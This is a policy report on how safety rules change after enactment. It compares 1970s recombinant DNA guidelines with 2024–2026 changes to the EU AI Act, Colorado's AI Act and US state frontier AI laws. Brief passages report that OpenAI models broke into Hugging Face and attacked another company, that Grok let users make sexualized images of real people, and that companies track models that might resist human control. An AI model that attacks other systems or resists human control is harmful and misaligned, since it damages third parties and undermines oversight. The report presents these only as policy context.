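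The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most academic medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines banned some experiments and assigned others to one of four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory following good practice, to P4, a sealed facility like those used for the deadliest germs. Scientists who broke the guidelines could lose their funding, but private companies did not have to follow them. The precautions could be very inconvenient. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene traveled to a British military laboratory because it had a suitable P4 facility.

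NIH began relaxing its guidelines for recombinant DNA research in December 1978, lowering the required containment for many experiments and exempting others. After further revisions in 1980 and 1982, scientists could do most of this work in ordinary laboratories.

Some of the evidence for lower risk was good. Most experiments used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that had lived in laboratories for decades. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss, who had urged great caution and spent years developing a safer strain, told NIH in 1977 that experiments with K-12 posed almost no danger to people. That June, infectious disease experts met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that scientists could not accidentally turn K-12 into a germ that caused epidemics.

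NIH scientists also tested the danger directly by putting DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into K-12 and exposing mice to the bacteria. These mice were much less likely to become infected than mice exposed to the virus itself. The test was strong because it was designed to detect the kind of harm people feared. But the scientists published their main results in 1979, after NIH had first relaxed the guidelines. A few critics also argued that some of the results showed a new danger.

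There was also pressure to relax the rules. In 1977 Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA, some of which would have covered private companies and imposed penalties. Scientists organized a lobbying campaign against them, and Congress passed none. Companies also had a growing interest in relaxing the rules. Genentech, founded in 1976, announced in 1978 that it had used bacteria to make human insulin, and drug companies wanted to produce such substances on a large scale.

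In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argues that this pressure influenced how scientists presented the evidence. According to Wright, a widely circulated summary of the Falmouth meeting emphasized the participants' agreement about epidemics but not their remaining doubts, such as whether K-12 might pass its new genes to hardier bacteria or whether a laboratory worker could become ill without starting an epidemic. Scientists then used the conclusions about K-12 to support relaxing the rules more broadly.

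NIH probably relaxed the guidelines because of the evidence, but pressure helps explain why it did so quickly and for so many experiments. Commercial lobbying explains the first changes less well, because the industry was still tiny in 1977 and scientists led the campaign in Congress. Those scientists were the leading experts on the danger, but they also had a stake in loosening the rules, which restricted their own work.

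In 2008 Berg wrote that researchers had carried out countless recombinant DNA experiments since Asilomar without a reported incident. This suggests the decision to loosen the rules turned out well, though it can't show that the evidence available in 1978 was enough to justify it.

NIH could revise its own guidelines in response to new evidence after consulting an advisory committee, whereas changing a detailed statute would have required a new vote in Congress. The same flexibility would have helped industry get the rules loosened even if the evidence had shown that strict rules were still needed. Bank capital rules have this problem, since regulators can relax them as easily as they can correct a mistake.

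### Distinguishing learning from lobbying

Officials often learn more about a rule while companies are lobbying to change it, so lobbying alone doesn't prove that a change was a mistake. A more useful test is what officials knew when they made the change and how closely they followed the evidence.

If officials have learned that a rule is too strict, they should be able to point to evidence that was available before they decided. Evidence that the rule has high economic costs or that the danger is small can justify loosening it, but officials who have learned only about the costs should still expect some loss of safety. The case for the 2026 capital proposals is mostly about economic costs, such as lending that has moved from banks to less regulated companies.

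The evidence should also come from a test that could have supported a stricter rule. If the mice in the polyoma experiment had become seriously ill, NIH would have struggled to relax the guidelines. An industry study that measures only the cost of compliance could not support a stricter rule.

Another sign of learning is that officials loosen a rule only for the cases the evidence covers. Exempting the smallest companies from expensive audits meets this standard fairly well. NIH's loosening of its rules meets it for E. coli K-12, but less clearly for other organisms. Raising a threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion because $50 billion was too low meets it poorly, since the same argument could equally support $100 billion.

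Officials who are learning should respond to bad news as well as good. They should tighten a rule after a failure it might have prevented, and keep collecting the information that would reveal a mistake. The Federal Reserve proposed higher capital requirements after the 2023 bank failures, but changed direction because of the banks' campaign against the proposal and a change of administration. It has since introduced monthly reports that let examiners take their concerns directly to senior officials, so it has learned something about supervision.

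A change of mind is also informative when it goes against a person's own interests or earlier position. Curtiss had worked for years on the idea that K-12 needed to be safer, which made the change of mind more credible. Coffee's admission that the $50 billion threshold was probably too low is useful for the same reason. Support from the companies that will save money is much weaker evidence.

| Change | Evidence of lower risk beforehand | Cuts limited to what the evidence covered | Most likely explanation |
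|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 exemption from control audits | Little, but good evidence of high costs | Mostly | Learning about costs |
| Failure to adopt bankers' pay rules | None | No | Lobbying |
| 2018 supervision threshold | Wide agreement that $50 billion was too low | Doubtful | Both |
| 2026 capital proposals | Disputed, with recent failures pointing the other way | Disputed | A change of administration and lobbying, with some learning about costs |
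| Recombinant DNA guidelines from 1978 | Good for K-12, weaker for other organisms | Partly | Mostly learning, hastened by pressure |

These judgments are uncertain, especially for finance, where the effects of even major reforms are unclear. *Why Financial Regulation Keeps Falling Short* notes that one measure of global systemic risk was higher than in 2008, and that nobody could be sure whether the Volcker rule had made finance safer. Uncertainty about whether a rule works also limits what regulators can learn from it.

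AI regulators would face a similar difficulty with rare catastrophes. If advanced AI had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would still be about a 90% chance of ten years without one, so a decade without a catastrophe would be a poor reason to repeal a safety rule. Experiments that try to produce the feared behavior under safe conditions, as the polyoma experiment did, can provide better evidence.

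AI developers have most of the relevant expertise and access, as molecular biologists did in the 1970s, but they have far more money at stake. Evidence about AI also goes out of date sooner. Scientists could keep relying on what they had learned about the K-12 strain of E. coli because it was much the same organism in 1982 as in 1977. Tests showing that one AI model is safe may provide little evidence about its successor's safety.

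## The EU AI Act and the Colorado AI Act after enactment

The European Union and Colorado each passed a broad AI law in 2024 and rewrote it in 2026, before its main duties took effect. The EU postponed its most demanding rules and trimmed some of them, but it also banned another use of AI and gave its central regulator more power. Colorado dropped its law's central duty and applied what remained to more companies. Both laws mainly address harm from particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, and only one part of the EU law concerns catastrophic risk.

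### The EU's original timetable

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. "High-risk" uses include sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan and controlling critical infrastructure, according to the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*. Providers of these systems must manage risks, document how the systems work and show that they comply. Separate duties apply to general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and underlie products such as chatbots.

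The act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its duties were to start in stages:

| Date | Rules due to start |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on certain practices |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems; labels on AI-generated content; fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2027 | Duties for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices |

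The first two stages began on time, but preparations for the third fell behind. Companies were supposed to prove compliance by following technical standards, but the European standards bodies had not finished writing them. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for enforcement, although the deadline had been August 2025.

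European leaders had also become more worried about competitiveness. In November 2024 they called for a "simplification revolution" in EU regulation. The Commission has since proposed ten packages of changes on subjects from farming to chemicals, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. One of them included the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Commission's proposal of November 19, 2025, to amend the AI Act.

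Negotiators from the Parliament and the member governments had expected to agree in late April 2026, but a disagreement over how the act should apply to products that already had their own safety laws delayed them, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They reached a deal in early May. The Parliament approved it on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council, which represents the governments, approved it on June 29. The amendment took effect on July 27, six days before the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems would have started.

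### What the EU delayed, narrowed, restored and added

The full text of the amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), makes dozens of changes. These are the most important for judging whether the act became stronger or weaker:

| Subject | Original act | After the amendment | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Duties start in August 2026 | Duties start on December 2, 2027 | Delayed |
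| High-risk AI in products | Duties start in August 2027 | Duties start on August 2, 2028 | Delayed |
| Machinery | The act's high-risk duties apply directly | The Commission must add matching requirements to a separate machinery law by August 2028 | Narrowed |
| Mid-sized firms | Same treatment as large firms | Simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines | Narrowed |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take steps to support it | Weakened |
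| Non-consensual sexual imagery | No specific ban | Ban from December 2, 2026 | Added |
| AI Office | Supervises some AI systems | Supervises more systems, with detailed powers to inspect and fine | Strengthened |

The relief for mid-sized firms covers companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business. For many violations, the act sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For mid-sized firms, the maximum is now the lower of the two. A mid-sized firm with a turnover of €100 million therefore faces a maximum fine of €3 million instead of €15 million.

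The delay also enlarged the exemption for high-risk systems already on sale when the duties start, which have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Under the original timetable, a hiring tool first sold in November 2027 would have had to meet the high-risk requirements from its first day. Now the company can keep selling it indefinitely without meeting them, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. For other systems, how much the exemption covers will depend largely on which changes regulators treat as significant.

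The Commission had wanted to go further. Some providers can exempt a system on the high-risk list by deciding that it poses no significant risk. The Commission proposed that they no longer have to register such systems in a public database. Negotiators restored the requirement, according to The Brussels Times, although providers have to submit less information under the final law. They also restored a "strict necessity" test for using sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to check an AI system for bias. This was a partial victory for privacy, because the amendment also lets more companies use such data if they pass the test.

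Legislators added the ban on sexual imagery to the Commission's pending proposal after an outcry over Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which had briefly let users create sexualized images of real people. One image showed the Swedish deputy prime minister in a bikini, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which summarizes a Politico report. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, initiated the ban. The elixir deaths of 1937 similarly led legislators to add a requirement to a bill they had started for other reasons.

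The EU ban covers AI systems designed to make nude images of people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. It also covers systems that can easily produce either kind of material and lack reasonable safeguards. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular "undressing" websites in the EU were still accessible, according to a German think tank cited by UA.News. One day is too short to judge the ban, but regulators still have a lot of enforcement to do.

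### General-purpose models and the AI Office

The amendment left the main duties for general-purpose models unchanged. All providers of these models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over the AI. These duties began in August 2025. The power to enforce them began on schedule on August 2, 2026 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The part of the act most relevant to catastrophic risk has therefore become stronger in practice.

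The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The amendment also gave it sole authority over most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or one from the same corporate group. The office now also supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines. For these systems, it can enter business premises, copy records and order access to the AI. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. National authorities keep authority over some areas, including most AI used by the police and banks.

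The office used its new powers over models within a month. On August 29 it sent formal requests for information to developers of some of the most advanced models, asking how they secure their models, arrange outside evaluations and monitor the models after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

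The office is limited more by its capacity than by its legal powers. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The amendment requires that the office have adequate resources but leaves the amount to the normal budget process. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the break-in from a company blog post.

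Legislators may have left the duties for general-purpose models alone for two reasons. First, these duties had already applied for almost a year, and companies could show compliance through a code of practice written for that purpose. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others had signed the code, though Meta had not. Nobody could therefore argue that the duties had to wait for missing standards. Second, the duties cover few companies, while the high-risk rules reach employers, banks, insurers and manufacturers in every member state. This would fit Pierson's observation that rules covering many industries unite more businesses against them. One amendment is not enough evidence to tell which reason mattered more.

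### Pressure on the EU

The amendment's preamble gives late standards and late national authorities as the main reasons for the delay. Companies had raised the same points. Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) says that the Commission acted after industry and others had repeatedly raised concerns about late standards and compliance costs. Pala (2026) reports that member governments were also worried. These accounts show that companies wanted relief and got some of it, but they do not link any particular change to a particular company's lobbying. The late standards could have led to a delay even without pressure from companies.

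The evidence that American pressure shaped the amendment is weaker. Soares reports that the Trump administration has increasingly criticized the EU's digital rules. When the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies. But if American pressure had been the main influence, the EU would probably have relaxed the duties for general-purpose models, since American companies make most of the leading ones. Instead, the most targeted relief went to machinery makers and mid-sized firms, which matter a lot to European governments. American companies still gain from the general delay, and such pressure could discourage the AI Office from imposing fines.

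### Retreat or repair

The EU presents its changes to the AI Act as a repair that will, according to the preamble, make compliance easier without reducing the protection the act was meant to provide. *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), from the law firm review Legal 500, calls "postponement" an incomplete description because the amendment also brought new prohibitions and stronger enforcement. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real", giving the EU more time without solving the underlying problem.

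People who want strict rules for high-risk systems have good reason to call the EU's changes to the AI Act a retreat. A job applicant rejected by a badly designed system in 2027 will lack protection that the original act would have provided from August 2026. The EU gave late standards as its reason for the changes, which justifies starting the duties later but not lowering the maximum fines for mid-sized firms once the duties have started. The argument for lower fines is about the cost of regulation to growing companies.

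The delay looks mostly like repair, because companies would have struggled to follow requirements that nobody had yet turned into usable standards. However, governments helped create the problem by failing to appoint regulators on time. Despite the extra time, Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had not appointed theirs in early December 2026, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments, according to UA.News.

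EU legislators set fixed dates for the high-risk duties instead of tying the dates to the publication of standards. Legal 500 therefore advises companies not to count on another extension. But the date legislators set in 2024 was also fixed, and they later extended it. If the standards or regulators are not ready in late 2027, companies and governments can again argue for a delay.

### Whether divided power protected the EU law

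Coffee suggested that European reforms last longer because power in the EU is divided. The AI Act is evidence against a strong version of this claim. The Commission proposed to amend the act less than 16 months after it entered into force, and the amendment became law about eight months later. The high-risk duties would have started on schedule if negotiations had failed, so either the Parliament or the governments could have kept the original timetable by refusing to agree, but neither did. Most participants shared worries about costs and competitiveness, as happened with the EU's delayed bank trading rules.

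Divided power may still have limited how much the EU cut. The Parliament and the governments restored requirements that the Commission wanted to drop, and they kept nearly all of the high-risk duties. Colorado, where one party held both the governorship and the legislature, took the same two years to rewrite its law and removed much more of it. Two cases can't establish a general pattern, and they aren't a clean test of Coffee's theory, which concerns reforms that follow a financial crash. Neither AI law followed a comparable disaster.

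### Colorado's first law

Colorado's AI Act, enacted in May 2024, was the first broad US state AI law. It applied to AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them, lend them money or give them medical care. The act required developers and businesses using these systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which a system treats people unfairly because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Businesses using the systems also had to assess each system's impact and run a program to manage its risks.

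Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act despite doubts. Immediately afterward, he and other leaders called for changes, according to a law firm's account on Mondaq. The legislature tried twice to amend the act and failed. On the second attempt, several competing bills died, and legislators could agree only to postpone the start from February to June 30, 2026. In October 2025, Polis set up a working group, which published a proposal in mid-March 2026.

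On April 9 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 act. It argued that designing an AI model is protected speech, and that the law would force it to redesign its product to reflect Colorado's views on fairness. On April 24 the US Justice Department asked to join the case, its first challenge to a state AI law. The federal court paused enforcement three days later, at the joint request of xAI and the state's attorney general. The legislature then passed a replacement, which Polis signed on May 14. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

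National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) says that the lawsuit appears to have influenced the new law's narrower approach, at least in part. But the working group published its proposal more than three weeks before xAI sued, and the legislature adopted that proposal almost word for word, so it is doubtful that the lawsuit explains the law's contents. The lawsuit more plausibly helped the bill pass, because rejecting it would have left legislators with a law that the state was not enforcing. President Trump's executive order against state AI laws had singled out Colorado's act before the group finished its work, so federal pressure could have affected the proposal itself. However, the governor's objections predated both the order and the lawsuit.

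### What Colorado removed and what it tightened

| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 act | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Duty of reasonable care | No specific duty; general discrimination law still applies | Weaker |
| Internal checks | Impact assessments and a risk-management program | None required | Weaker |
| Discrimination that a company discovers | Report to the attorney general | No report required | Weaker |
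| Banks and credit unions | Exempt | Covered | Stricter |
| Small businesses | Some exemptions | No exemption | Stricter |
| Decisions that go against someone | Explanation and a right to appeal | Explanation within 30 days and review by a trained person who can overrule the system | Stricter |
| AI's role in a decision | "Substantial factor" | More than a trivial factor, with more exempt uses | Disputed |
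| Violations | No guaranteed time to fix them | 60 days to fix most of them, until 2030 | Weaker |
| Start date | February 2026, later June 2026 | January 2027 | Delayed |

Lawyers disagree about some of these changes. One firm says the new law applies to fewer uses of AI, since it exempts advertising, clerical work and other routine tasks. Another, also writing on Mondaq, thinks the new test for AI's role in a decision may be easier to meet and calls the act "far from a deregulatory measure". The two firms also disagree about whether the exemption for health care organizations widened or narrowed. The attorney general has to write rules on some of the consumer rights by January, and may also clarify what role AI must play in a decision.

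The larger change is that the law now focuses on letting people challenge unfair decisions rather than on preventing them. Suppose a bank's software wrongly rejects loan applications from women more often than similar ones from men. The 2024 act would have required a covered business to look for this problem before anyone complained, though it exempted many banks. Under the new law, a woman the bank rejects can get an explanation, correct false data and ask for a person to review the decision. This may help her, but one rejection doesn't reveal a pattern. If few people ask for a review, the bank may never notice that its software is unfair.

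The second law firm expects many businesses to keep assessing their systems because they will need to explain decisions and defend themselves in court. Some had already adopted assessment procedures to prepare for the 2024 act. Continued assessments would reduce the effect of the cut, but a business could stop them whenever they became inconvenient.

Colorado is still regulating AI, but it seems to have moved from one broad law toward several narrow ones. In 2026 Polis also signed laws on conversational AI, the use of AI in health insurance decisions, and AI in psychotherapy. The law that replaced the Colorado AI Act may not survive either, since the plaintiffs have indicated that they may extend their lawsuit to it.

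### Where each law ended up

Neither law was simply tightened or cut back. The verdict depends on the measure:

| Measure | EU | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Duties | Mostly intact, with one new ban | Cut back on prevention, tightened on individual rights |
| Scope | Narrower for machinery and some product features | More sectors and small firms, but more exempt uses |
| Timetable | Cut back by 12 to 16 months | Cut back by 11 months in total |
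| Enforcement | Tightened on paper, with a small staff | Mixed; fines of up to $20,000 per violation, but time to fix most violations first |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Left in place and now enforceable | None |

The EU mainly delayed its AI Act, though it also narrowed some provisions and strengthened others. Colorado removed the duty most important to its law's original purpose, which specifically required businesses to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Colorado's rules now apply more widely, which is a gain, but the duties they impose are weaker.

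Colorado legislators postponed their act after failing to agree on amendments, which gave them time to replace it with a much weaker law. The EU's high-risk rules could also be weakened further before December 2027. But they could take effect as planned, because the EU made the changes it wanted when it delayed the rules, whereas Colorado's first delay left the dispute over amendments unresolved.

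The EU and Colorado both changed their laws before the main duties took effect, so neither could have learned from how those duties worked. The laws had also gained few of the supporters that policy feedback depends on. No applicant had yet won a job or a loan because of the high-risk rules, and companies that had put off compliance had little stake in keeping those rules. The main exception was the EU's duties for general-purpose models, which companies were already working under and which the EU left unchanged.

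These cases are only indirect evidence about rules against catastrophic risk. Most of the lobbying and bargaining concerned rules on ordinary business uses of AI, which affect far more companies than a safety rule for frontier developers would. The EU's rules for the most advanced models are a closer comparison, and they have fared better so far. But the AI Office has been able to enforce them only since August 2026, and companies may resist them more once it starts imposing fines.

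## Frontier AI safety rules in the United States

American rules for the most capable AI models have consisted of one presidential order, since revoked, and laws in California, New York and Illinois. Each state borrowed heavily from the one before, and the later laws are stricter in several respects. But California's law, the only one fully in force, did not require OpenAI to report the best-known AI security incident of 2026. Developers can also now train some of their strongest models with too little computation for any of the three laws to cover them.

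### A rule that one president could undo

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president emergency powers over industry, to make developers report to the federal government. Developers had to describe the training, the protection of the model's weights and the results of safety tests for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data. These thresholds were to apply only until the Department of Commerce set its own criteria. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never issued a final version.

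President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. He would have needed Congress to repeal a statute that imposed the same duties. The order had also had little time to give auditors, officials or companies a reason to defend it.

Federal officials chose the order's threshold of 10^26 operations as a stopgap, but it has outlasted the order. California, New York and Illinois all adopted it to set the scope of permanent laws.

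In June 2026, Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It requires less of companies than Biden's order did, because they can decline the review, and the next president could revoke it just as easily.

### From a veto to three state laws

California's legislature passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have made developers assess whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, pay for yearly outside audits and maintain a kill switch, according to Mission Local (2026). Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) adds that the bill contained prohibitions on deployment and would have created a regulatory board. Eight of California's members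 of Congress objected that the risks were hypothetical. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing among other things that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also written by State Senator Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It does not require audits or a kill switch, and it does not prohibit deployment. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

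Legislators also narrowed SB 53 before they passed it. They raised the revenue at which a developer counts as large from $100 million to $500 million, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Analysts for the California State Assembly said amendments had limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Late changes also reduced the number of employees the law protects, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives its new protections only to employees whose job includes dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents.

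New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California passed its own law. Governor Kathy Hochul threatened to veto the bill unless legislators replaced its text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). City & State New York (2025) describes Hochul's proposal as a complete rewrite, which legislative leaders strengthened before she signed the bill in December.

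| Subject | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | After the agreement with the governor | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that pose an unreasonable risk | Developers may not release them | Developers must assess and report the risk | Weaker |
| "Distilled" models, which learn to imitate a larger one | Covered | Not covered | Narrower |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Weaker |
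| Deaths or serious injuries that define the worst harms | 100 | More than 50 | Stricter |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | None |
| Oversight | Attorney general | New office, paid for by large developers, with the attorney general still bringing cases | Stricter |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 | Delayed |

Legislators had already dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections from the bill before June.

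Legally, Hochul signed the June version, and a second law repealed and replaced it. She signed the second law on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both sides had agreed on the replacement before the first signature, so the episode is better evidence of how the state passed the law than of what happens to laws afterward. A researcher who counted every change after enactment would still record a sharp weakening of the RAISE Act within 14 weeks.

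Illinois was the next state to pass a frontier AI safety law. Its House passed SB 315 unanimously in May 2026 (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. The law closely follows the California and New York texts but adds a yearly independent audit, the first such requirement in the country. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor is entitled to see unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes.

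| Measure | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue at which the fullest duties apply | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
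| Safety framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline when lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

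The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that barely passes the revenue test, whereas the EU's AI Act allows fines of 3% of revenue for many violations.

### Whether stricter laws elsewhere count as strengthening

None of the three states has made its own frontier AI law stricter since enacting it. California has not amended SB 53, and New York's one amendment mostly cut back the RAISE Act. But a large developer that operates nationwide will still face stricter duties each year through 2028. In 2026, it has 15 days to report an incident. From January 2027, it will have 72 hours in New York and Illinois, and from 2028 it will also need an audit in Illinois.

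Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a "de facto national compliance standard", because developers will operate their models in all three states. Lawmakers estimate that these states make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026). A developer is unlikely to write a separate safety framework for each state, and it must publish a summary of its Illinois audit, which Californians can also read. In terms of what companies have to do, the rules have become stronger.

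This kind of strengthening is less secure than an amendment to SB 53 would be. Only the Illinois attorney general can punish a developer for skipping an audit, and Illinois could end the requirement by repealing it. Illinois has also restored only part of what California dropped from SB 1047. None of the three laws requires a kill switch or prohibits the release of a dangerous frontier model.

The drafters of the later laws copied whole sections of SB 53, which shows its influence more clearly than the order of events alone. SB 53 helped weaken the New York law by giving a reluctant governor a milder text to substitute for a stronger bill. In Illinois, it helped strengthen the rules, because supporters could add audits to a base that was already accepted. MultiState had predicted in January 2026 that safety advocates would try to add audit requirements to the existing laws. The Illinois House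 voted almost two months before OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked another company, so that incident can't explain why Illinois went further.

Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, calls SB 53 a critical first step, meant to produce evidence about AI risks that will inform later policy. New York has gone further by creating an office that can consider additional reporting requirements without a new law, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The office will also recommend changes to the act every year from 2028. Rules in other fields were tightened partly because officials learned where the law failed and could regularly report it, and New York's officials will be able to do the same. Large developers must pay the office's costs, and unlike the EPA's budget for chemical reviews, the office's budget doesn't depend on a fee that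 expires.

### What a fixed compute threshold misses

All three laws count the operations used in a model's original training and in later fine-tuning. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that, when California passed SB 53, outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations. Since then, higher spending on computing may have moved some developers' models above this threshold, and better algorithms may have moved others below it.

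Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched two years later with about 2.8 × 10^24 operations, one thirty-sixth as many.

| Years later | Operations needed for the same capability | Above 10^26 | Above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
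| 0 | 10^26 | At the line | Yes |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | No | No |

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 (last column), as Anthropic has proposed, would make up for about 15 months of progress in algorithms. Legislators would then have to lower it again.

This calculation assumes a fixed level of capability, but the laws are meant to cover frontier models. If developers used every gain in efficiency to build something stronger, their best models might stay above 10^26 while their previous best became cheap enough for smaller companies to copy. California's legislators anticipated this in SB 53, which includes a finding that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

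Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some at the frontier, already fall below the compute threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. The number of models above the threshold may therefore have been even lower than the few that analysts counted in 2025.

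The effect on coverage depends on whether the developer has any model above the threshold. Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains one research model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sells three others that each took 8 × 10^25. The research model makes it a large frontier developer in all three states. But its framework has to cover only that model, and the company doesn't have to publish transparency reports on the three it sells or report incidents involving them. If it had never started training the research model, none of the three laws would apply to it.

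California's whistleblower protections are an exception. They cover dangers from any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes, so an employee could report a risk from one of the three smaller models. The Illinois protections cover catastrophic risks from frontier models and violations of the act, so their coverage could shrink along with the rest of the law's. New York's act has no whistleblower protections.

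Outsiders can't easily tell which models the laws cover. SB 53 requires developers to publish a new frontier model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not the computation used to train it. At a hearing in August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. New York and Illinois will publish lists of large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, showing which companies consider themselves covered. Developers may still publish safety information about models below the computation threshold, as many did before the laws existed, but the laws won't require them to.

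California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature by January 1, 2027, and every year after, on whether to update the definitions, but it can't change them itself. An earlier version of SB 1047 would have let a state regulator update the definition of a covered model from 2027, according to the California State Assembly. That power could have kept the law up to date without a vote, but a regulator under pressure could also have used it to exempt more models.

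### Frameworks that companies write and revise

The central duty in all three laws is for a company to follow a document that it writes itself. SB 53 calls this document a framework and lists ten subjects it must address, such as how the company decides that a model is dangerous, who reviews its safeguards and how it protects unreleased weights. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them. A company that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need the state's approval.

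A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined, which gives it a reason to promise less. For example, a company that promises to test every model for 30 days breaks the law if it stops after 20, while a company that promises "appropriate" testing probably doesn't. The Illinois audits will also check whether companies comply with their own standards, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, so an auditor could give a good report to a company that had lowered its standards the month before.

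Companies have revised their safety policies in both directions:

- In April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as one of the main dangers it tracks. It also said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.
- In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks its framework covers, and said more about models that might resist human control.
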